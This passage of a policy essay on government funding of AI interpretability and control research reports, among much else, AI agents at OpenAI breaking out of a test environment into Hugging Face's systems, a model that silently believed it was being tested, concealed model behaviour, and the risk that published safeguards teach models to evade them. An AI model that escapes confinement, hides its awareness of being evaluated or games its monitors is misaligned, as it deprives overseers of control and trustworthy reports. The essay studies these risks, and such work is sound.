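Anthropic published compatible results in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in an open Llama model is active on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds the word "John" to both answers. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

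Twelve months would probably have been long enough for this research, since Cammarata spent "many months" on it and Shone and Dunlap worked within Anthropic's fellowship programme. But its subject would have made it hard to fund. A reviewer at the start of 2026 could have cited the 2023 scores and reasonably concluded that neurons were a dead end. The applicant would also have had to explain why a defence agency needed a better account of an old image classifier.

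A proposal about language models would have had a better chance. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do, and had used neurons to trace how a model reaches its answers. The applied half of Anthropic's project would have fitted best. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a trained classifier. Neurons also helped auditors find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model, the problem TrojAI had worked on.

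So an operational contract would probably have paid people to apply the new results, but not to pursue the doubts that led to them. This did no harm because Anthropic and Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, funded that research themselves. A government programme would have done damage if it had hired the same people for a year to improve sparse autoencoders. However, the results are only weeks old, and a reviewer who rejected a proposal to return to neurons may turn out to have been partly right.

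### Does automated research make it cheaper to change topics?

AI agents did much of the routine work in the neuron studies. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, used agents to write descriptions of what neurons do, then tested whether each description predicted its neuron's activity. A person could not do this for every neuron in a large model.

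Myers estimated that scientists needed about four times the usual funding to make even a modest change of topic, but that estimate comes from a time when people had to learn each new method and run their own experiments. AI agents can now do part of that work. If a group normally spends six months of a one-year project learning a new area, and agents cut this to six weeks, its productive time rises from six months to about ten and a half. A short contract then becomes much more attractive to newcomers.

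Nobody has repeated Myers's measurements for automated research, but automation has probably made switching topics easier, more so for experiments than for judgement. Agents can check a million neurons, but Cammarata's suspicion of the old evidence came partly from having helped to produce it. Easier switching would make researchers more responsive to what sponsors want. It would also make it easier for them to return to their own questions afterwards, which would reduce the damage if a programme ended suddenly. If computing becomes the main cost of research, the organisations that supply it will gain influence over which problems are studied.

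### Access and independent tests

Access to leading models could help interpretability research more than a grant would. Nanda and colleagues think Lindsey's team at Anthropic succeeded partly because it was among the first to look inside new models and had data from those models' training. The team once spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal before it found something useful. Nanda and colleagues think such open-ended exploration is easier to justify when there is so much nobody has examined.

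Outsiders have much less to work with. In July 2026, AI agents running a test at OpenAI broke out of their confined environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they could not question the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody outside OpenAI had the chance to try interpretability tools on the incident, though today's tools might not have explained it, since they work poorly on long tasks.

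The same limit affects the neuron results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, praises Goodfire's work but notes that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to companies' models with unpublished designs. Anthropic has taken a partial step towards openness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The company released the training code and versions of the tool for open models, so other researchers can test the method, though they can't repeat the audit of Opus 4.6.

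Interpretability badly needs such tests. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found signs of brain activity using the standard statistics of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that many interpretability methods have the same fault, because they produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. If a method explains a trained network 80 per cent of the time and a random one 75 per cent of the time, most of its success does not depend on what the network learned. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

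A company gains little by showing that its own published explanation was an artefact, and an academic gains more from inventing a method than from repeating somebody else's experiment. A government could therefore pay for replication and testing that the next likely funder wouldn't. DARPA's Explainable AI programme and TrojAI both paid for systematic testing, and both produced results that were uncomfortable for the methods' inventors.

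### Insight that also helps attackers

A correct explanation of how a model refuses harmful requests can help someone make it stop refusing. Nanda and colleagues mention this as a prediction that would confirm the explanation. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model appeared to hide it instead. Developers need to know this before they rely on those methods, but the finding also helps attackers, who learn that the knowledge may still be there.

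A defence sponsor would have more reason than a university to keep such results secret. The case for secrecy is fairly weak, because an attacker needs access to a model's internals to use most of the results. Attackers usually have that access only to open models, whose safeguards they could already try to remove by retraining. To get it for a company's closed model, they would first have to steal the weights. A stronger argument for secrecy is that the results could speed up AI development, since a company that understands its models better can presumably improve them faster. But companies already do this research, so government funding would add only a little to that risk.

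| Effect on interpretability | Against the same money without conditions | Against the next likely funder | Against the most valuable research |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people and computing | No difference | Clear gain | Probable gain |
| Shorter, more applied projects | Loss | Little change | Loss if the ambitious bet would have paid off |
| Restricted participation | Loss | Loss for foreign academics and nonprofits | Loss |
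| Restricted publication | No loss so far | Possible gain, because companies delay some papers | Small loss at most |
| Sudden withdrawal | Loss if the other grants would have lasted | Loss if researchers turned down steadier jobs | Loss of trained students |

Government money would probably leave interpretability better off than the next likely funder would. Confidence in this is moderate, because AI Forge has published no results yet and much depends on whether researchers get inside the best models. Requiring twelve-month operational projects would distort the field compared with giving the same money without conditions, and confidence in that is fairly high. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the distortion would do much harm, because that depends on whether projects like ARC's will work.

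### Control research suits a short contract

Control researchers lose much less from practical deadlines. They try to keep particular systems safe in particular jobs, so many of them would choose problems whose solutions have an obvious user even if funders set no conditions. A safeguard that held against last year's model also has to be tested again on the next one, so a series of one-year projects suits this work better than a five-year plan.

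Government agencies can also supply real tasks, real access rules and staff who know what damage a mistake would do, all of which academics find hard to recreate. If a control method slows an analyst's work too much, the agency will notice. Many university researchers already work on computer security and are used to thinking about an opponent, so they could probably move into control research easily. Automated experiments should make the move even easier.

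The sponsor's wording is a bigger danger than its deadlines. *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge*, a version of the call posted on LessWrong, a forum many alignment researchers use, summed up control as "ensuring reliable performance". A programme could in good faith spend its whole control budget on reliability and add little to control as researchers understand it. But this is no great loss compared with funding from AI companies, the next likely funder, because they also have strong commercial reasons to pay for reliability.

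Limits on who may take part could do more harm, because neither Redwood Research, which did much to found the field, nor many young academics can lead an AI Forge project. Vetting is a further complication. Sternstein (2026) reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that, after a watchdog criticised understaffing, the Pentagon turned to AI to vet the professors it funds. Experts warned that confusion about research partnerships could let real espionage go undetected unless people make the final judgement.

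Vetting could also wrongly flag many professors through honest mistakes. In an invented example where 20 of 10,000 professors have ties that should worry officials, a tool that flags 90 per cent of those 20 and 2 per cent of the others will flag 18 people correctly and about 200 wrongly. The argument for vetting is stronger in control than in interpretability, because someone who helps to build a safeguard for a government system may learn how the agency uses it. But AI Forge's university teams don't work on classified systems, so vetting them has little benefit for now.

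### Would better control hide the warnings?

Some people concerned about AI risk doubt that anyone should fund more control research now. GabrielKS explains why in *The Warning Shot vs. Doom Balance Is Better for White-Box Control*. Today's models can cause only limited harm, so a failure such as the Hugging Face break-in warns the public while doing fairly little damage. Control might prevent such warnings today but fail against more dangerous models later. GabrielKS thinks this objection applies less to methods that inspect a model's internal activity than to methods that look only at its behaviour.

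This is a weak reason to withhold funding, since it means accepting real harm to strangers in the hope that somebody will draw the right lesson. Control also produces warnings. When a safeguard stops an AI system from doing something dangerous, the record of the attempt can alarm people almost as much as a successful attempt would, but only if they hear about it. A company may prefer not to tell them, but a government agency could classify the record, and then the public would get no warning.

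### Should researchers publish their defences?

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text, including research papers, so a published description of a safeguard may end up in the training data of a system it will later have to contain. Authors can mark a page to request that developers leave it out, but developers may miss the marker, and summaries and copies usually don't carry it. Models that can search the web could also find the paper after training. These are the main reasons for limited disclosure, which could mean delaying a paper, leaving out details, or sharing them only with people who need them.

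Cryptographers have followed the opposite principle for more than a century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything but the key. The rule is practical because an army can change a key in a minute but may need years to replace a cipher. Publishing a design also lets friendly researchers find faults before enemies do. Shumow and Ferguson could point out the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the design.

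Some parts of control resemble a cipher's key. Researchers can publish how a safeguard works and how often it fails while the organisation using it keeps its own settings and test cases private, just as a tax office can announce that it audits returns at random without revealing which ones it will choose. The resemblance is not exact, because anyone can count the possible keys of a published cipher, but nobody can put such a number on a safeguard for AI systems.

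A safeguard that works only while the AI system has no information about it is also unreliable. Secrecy is unusually hard to keep because researchers now use AI models to write code, run experiments and edit papers. A lab might hide its methods from every foreign government and still show them to a model closely related to the one it wants to contain. Kerckhoffs's principle should therefore apply to methods and failure rates, while disclosure of a live system's details should be limited. New methods are the hardest case. A short delay in publishing may be reasonable when a paper reveals a weakness in a safeguard already in use, as it is for an unpatched software flaw.

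AI Forge prefers open-source licences, but *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade, describes sharing among members of the programme's research forum. Sharing only within so large a forum would not keep much secret, but it would exclude Redwood Research and most foreign critics. Classification would hurt control researchers more than interpretability researchers, because control researchers learn whether a defence works mainly by letting hostile experts attack it.

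### What if the sponsor also wants to deploy the system?

DARPA bases AI Forge partly on the hypothesis that this research can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Its report on the 15 challenges (2026) also describes a strategic aim to "de-risk" the problems so that leading AI companies will invest in them. These aims are legitimate. An agency that will use a system has good reason to want safeguards that work, since its own staff may suffer if they fail, and it can see the consequences of failure more easily than a philanthropist can.

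Better control may increase total risk. Suppose an unprotected system causes a serious incident once in 10,000 tasks, and a cautious agency gives it only 10,000 tasks a year. A new safeguard cuts the rate to one in 50,000, so the agency raises the number of tasks to 100,000. Expected incidents rise from one a year to two, although each task is five times safer. The extra work may well be worth the added risk, but the people who decide should know they are accepting it.

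The sponsor's interest could also affect which results researchers look for. An agency can immediately use a finding that a safeguard is good enough to permit deployment, while a finding that it should wait is much less welcome, even though it is just as informative. Researchers may be applying for another award a few months later, and they can work out which result the agency hopes for, so its preference can influence their work even if officials suppress nothing.

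AI companies have the same conflict and also sell the systems, so a government that funds control research is no worse in this respect than the next likely funder. But the US government has more roles than a company. Its agencies help set AI Forge's questions, expect to use the answers, test models through CAISI and can classify the results if a system fails. A philanthropist has none of these roles, and so is better placed to pay for a study that might give an agency reason to stop using a system.

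Sudden withdrawal of funding is also more dangerous once a system is in use. If an interpretability programme ends, students lose their funding and some experiments remain unfinished. If the team that maintains a safeguard breaks up, the agency may keep using the system, and updates to the model could gradually make the safeguard useless.

| Effect on control research | Against the same money without conditions | Against the next likely funder | Against the most valuable research |
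|---|---|---|---|
| More people and computing | No difference | Gain, mostly outside companies | Probable gain |
| Shorter, more applied projects | Small loss | Gain, from realistic tasks | Gain if researchers assume an untrustworthy system |
| Restricted participation | Loss | Loss for nonprofits and foreign researchers | Loss |
| Restricted publication | Small loss so far, large if agencies classify failures | Depends on what companies would have published | Large loss if it hides failures |
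| Sudden withdrawal | Loss | Loss, since a company would maintain its own safeguards | Large loss once agencies depend on the work |

Government funding would probably help control research more than interpretability in the next few years, because control research suits practical one-year projects and agencies can offer realistic problems. Confidence in this is moderate to high as long as the results stay public and the projects include systems that may be working against their operators. Confidence that the funding would make AI systems safer overall is low, because agencies may use the better safeguards to justify riskier deployments. It would fall further if agencies began to classify the failures as secret.

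## Which funding terms keep a field open and useful?

A scientist who has to report results in twelve months will choose different experiments from one who has five years, even if both get the same funding each year. So the terms of government funding may affect alignment research as much as the amount. Two studies, one of biologists and one of companies selling to the US Air Force, measured the effect of such terms using unusually good comparison groups.

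### Biologists with room to fail

In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research charity, appointed biologists for five years at a time and let them choose and change their own projects. It tolerated early failure and gave scientists about two more years of support if it didn't renew their appointments. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a particular project and was hard to renew without results.

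*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993–1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied on ordinary grants. It gave the most weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign of riskier research. But total output rose slightly more than the number of flops, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share in the top 1 per cent rose by about two-fifths. The subject keywords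 on their papers also moved further from their earlier work, which is better evidence of exploration.

HHMI also gave its scientists more money and prestige, and it may have spotted promise that their records didn't show. The study can't separate these factors from the long appointment or the freedom to change topic. For alignment researchers, the freedom may matter more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team could drop sparse autoencoders because it had no five-year grant to improve them.

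### Companies that chose their own topics

Starting in 2018, the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small companies at the same time. In conventional competitions, it asked for a specific product, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open competitions, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 companies that had not previously won an award from this programme. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the available budget determined the cut-off for winning. Companies just below the cut-off were probably much like those just above it, so a jump in later success at that point shows the effect of winning. The gains below are in percentage points.

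| | Open topic | Specified topic |
|---|---|---|
| Usual first award | $50,000 for 3 months | $150,000 for 9 months |
| Chance of a military contract outside the programme | +11.4 | No gain |
| Chance of venture capital investment | +12 | No gain |
| Chance of a patent | +8.9 | No gain |
| Chance of more awards from the same programme | No effect | Probable rise |

If we count only first awards, the Air Force spent about $440,000 on open topics for each extra company that won a military contract. That estimate has a wide margin of error, but the difference between open and specified topics persisted across many checks. Open topics attracted younger companies, but even among 507 companies that had applied to a specified topic before trying an open one, winning an open award raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, hidden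 differences between applicants could explain about half of the gap in contracts and investment.

The result only partly applies to alignment research. Many of the companies were already developing something for civilian customers, and the award helped them find a second buyer. A university group with a new theory of deception has no product to sell, and patent counts would be a poor measure of the theory's value. AI Forge's challenges are also much broader than a request for aircraft paint, and Howell and colleagues found that even among the specified topics, winners in the broader ones produced more and better patents. Their study therefore gives some reason to add an open category, but little reason to scrap AI Forge's 15 challenges.

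Both studies support letting researchers choose the problem. The HHMI study also supports long-term funding, but the successful Air Force awards lasted a third as long as the unsuccessful ones.

### The Navy's generous years

The US military once gave university scientists similar freedom. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which Congress created in 1946, paid for research in almost every field, often with no direct use to the Navy. Piore's *Investment in Basic Research* (1948) describes ONR's physical sciences division, which he ran. The division spent about $20 million a year on some 500 projects, usually around $20,000 each. Scientists proposed the projects, and ONR judged each one on its merit, the investigators' ability, its value for training students and its possible use to the Navy.

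The Navy had practical reasons for this. The wartime draft had deprived the country of one or two generations of graduate students, according to Piore, and naval officers wanted to keep working with the scientists they had met during the war. But the programme's breadth owed a lot to chance. Wang, in *The History of Science in the United States* (2001), explains that Vice Admiral Harold Bowen had wanted ONR to develop nuclear propulsion. That work went to the Navy's Bureau of Ships instead, and a group of reserve officers who wanted close ties with universities came to dominate ONR's plans. The summary of Sapolsky's *Science and the Navy* attributes ONR's support for science largely to a "bureaucratic accident". No civilian science foundation existed until 1950, so ONR had little competition.

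*Basic research in the Office of Naval Research* (Gray, 1951) reports that in late 1950 the Chief of Naval Research said about 90 per cent of ONR's more than 1,200 research programmes were basic research with no applied conditions attached. The Chief was answering a newspaper editorial that had slighted military science, so he had reason to stress the researchers' freedom. Historians still disagree about how real that freedom was. Some think ONR's generosity was partly a way to draw scientists towards military problems. Forman took this view of physics as a whole.

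Scientists' freedom to do pure research with Navy money had little protection. When the Navy's research budget fell in the late 1940s, officers asked why they were paying for pure science. The Korean War and Sputnik helped the Office of Naval Research answer them, but the office became more cautious about how it justified the work. The Vietnam War then damaged relations with universities, and the Mansfield Amendment required military-funded research to have a military purpose.

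Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, traced what followed. Military funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities then employed fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave, many for industry. The armed forces lost too, since fewer PhDs entered the defence industry. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science rose for the first few years, when the cuts could have seemed to be working, and then went into a long decline.

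The head of the Office of Naval Research wants it to concentrate on subjects that companies ignore but that will matter in 15 years, according to Defense One's *Navy scientists seek tech breakthroughs in areas that companies ignore* (2026).

### Who pays, and for how long

The damage from those cuts is the best evidence for having several independent funders. The stem cell researchers who recovered fastest from the 2001 restrictions were those who could find other money. Piore wanted several agencies to support basic research because a monopoly might become narrow and restrictive, though he was also defending ONR's place alongside a future science foundation.

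Applying to several funders separately takes applicants more time. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications took two weeks, together they took about 31 person-years, worth some £3 million at £100,000 a year. If three funders each held such a competition for the same applicants, the cost would be about £9 million, a third of what the project awarded. The Alignment Project avoided this by pooling money from more than a dozen backers. But its applicants also depended on one selection process, and they all lost out when the second round did not open as promised.

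The HHMI study supports long grants, though it measured a whole package of terms, not just grant length. Long grants leave less room for newcomers. A fund with a fixed yearly budget that makes five-year grants can start only a fifth as many each year as one that makes one-year grants of the same annual size. Long grants can also tie people to questions that stop mattering, as ARIA feared when it cancelled its competition. A grant to a person or team avoids much of this problem because the holder can change topic without asking, but the funder has to accept that it may not get the project it chose.

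### Who judges the work, and who may read it

An agency that will use the results may prefer some answers to others, which is the main argument for letting a separate panel of experts choose and assess projects. NIST's experience with Dual_EC_DRBG shows the risk of relying too heavily on an adviser with a stake in the outcome. Piore thought federal money need not limit scientists' freedom "provided the agency is concerned only with research". ONR used outside committees for chemistry and nuclear physics, but in electronics it consulted the Navy's own scientists because they knew the subject well.

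The Air Force study weakens the general case for independent judges, because expert government evaluators scored the proposals in the successful open competitions. Those evaluators presumably wanted technology that worked, so independence matters most for studies an agency may not welcome, such as those that could delay deployment. Independent judges are also further from the real task, and in a field as small as interpretability many of them will know the applicants. An independent panel may not last, either. The law that created ONR also set up an independent civilian advisory committee, which ended in 2019, according to the Office of Naval Research's *History Research Guide*.

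Settling publication rights before work begins has stronger support from experience. Rivest waited until September 1981 for a grant while MIT and NSF argued over a review clause. *Research in Human Relations and Training* described ONR's contracts in 1950 as offering scientists freedom to "initiate, explore, teach, and publish". Only three of the 500 university projects that Piore counted were classified. If part of a project needed secrecy, ONR and the university decided whether to continue that part on campus or move it to a naval or commercial laboratory. NSDD-189 and AI Forge's terms now give university researchers similar assurance.

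A contract that protects open publication may leave the government unable to hold back an unexpected dangerous result, like the bird flu papers. The contract could allow a short delay in a few named cases. Moving the secret part of the work elsewhere, as ONR did, keeps the university's research open but can take the most interesting question away from the person who found it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether deadlines for releasing restricted results help a field, so the case for them rests on examples of long delays. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, and IBM's designers waited about 20 years to explain how they had protected DES. President Obama's 2009 order requires officials to set a declassification date, but that date can be up to 25 years away, and some information can stay secret longer. That is far too long for research on AI models, which companies replace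 within months.

Software security offers a better model. Google's team of bug hunters normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and companies fix most flaws in time. A similar deadline for publishing weaknesses in AI safeguards would make officials justify each extension. It would also sometimes reveal a weakness while people were still exposed to it, since an agency may not be able to repair a safeguard as quickly as a company can patch a program.

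### Questions a government would rather avoid

The funding term with the least direct evidence behind it is reserving money for problems the state has an interest in ignoring, such as its own misuse of AI. The closest precedent is the Human Genome Project, whose American government funders set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their budgets for research on its ethical, legal and social effects. This funding created a lasting academic field, but critics complained that the research had little influence on policy. The precedent shows that a research agency can fund work on the consequences of its own programme.

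Reserving five per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million would cost only £1.35 million, or three average awards. The harder problem is that officials could spend the reserved money on uncontroversial questions and then say they had dealt with the subject. A civilian science agency would be a better judge of which studies to fund than a security agency. NSF refused when the NSA asked it to block Rogaway's award, and two decades later it funded his work on privacy. But NSF is still part of the government, so philanthropists would have to pay for the studies that no agency would fund.

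### If AI can replace researchers in 2027

All these terms assume that research has time to produce results. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think there may be very little. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Simple extrapolations of several trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

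If forecasts that AI will soon be able to replace human researchers are right, a five-year grant that starts in January 2027 will still have most of its term to run when that happens. Results that arrive before then could influence how companies build and supervise AI systems, so they would be worth much more than results in 2031. In that case, officials would do better to name the most urgent problems and pay people to work on them immediately.

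The forecast is uncertain. Less than three months earlier, the speed-up the group now infers had less than a 4 per cent chance under even its most aggressive model. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors. But the surprise was that progress looked faster than expected, and a funder can't sensibly plan as if the forecast were certainly wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much the date matters. Suppose a short grant produces work worth 1 whatever happens. A long grant produces work worth 1.96, to borrow HHMI's advantage in highly cited papers, but nothing if AI replaces researchers first. With *p* as the chance of that, the long grant is better if:

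1.96 × (1 − *p*) > 1

This holds when *p* is below about 0.49. Someone who puts the chance at 70 per cent without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown at 30 per cent, gets *p* = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the two grants are equally good. The calculation overstates the benefit of long grants, because HHMI's advantage came partly from money and selection. It also shows why a slowdown matters. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, and governments that agreed to one would need trained people with time to work on hard problems.

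Directed programmes have sometimes been very fast. The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development spent nearly half a billion dollars and helped produce radar, the proximity fuse and large quantities of penicillin, according to *The History of Science in the United States*. These projects built on existing science, and users could tell whether the results worked. Testing safeguards on current models is similar work, so the objection is largely right for much of control research.

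Government funding works less well when officials don't know what to ask for. DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran for four years and its first speech programme ran for five, and the results of both were hard to measure. TrojAI ran for about three years before its teams could properly study large language models.

Letting applicants choose the topic can produce results quickly, though open-ended basic research can be slow. The Air Force's open awards lasted three months, and their benefits were visible within a year. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, with help from a loosely worded grant, found RSA within about a year of Diffie and Hellman's paper. By contrast, the Office of Naval Research supported one Caltech group's work on light atomic nuclei for 25 years, according to its *Naval Research Reviews* (1986). The group's most famous paper, on how stars make the elements, appeared in 1957, 11 years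 after the first contract.

Much of the delay in 2025 and 2026 came before any research began. AI Forge still had no active projects 13 months after the AI Action Plan called for it, even though its organisers had chosen the problems themselves. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, took six weeks to fund Resolution. Awards made that quickly get less scrutiny and tend to go to people the funder already knows. But a government that takes the 2027 forecast seriously could save more time by speeding up its decisions than by narrowing the topics it funds.
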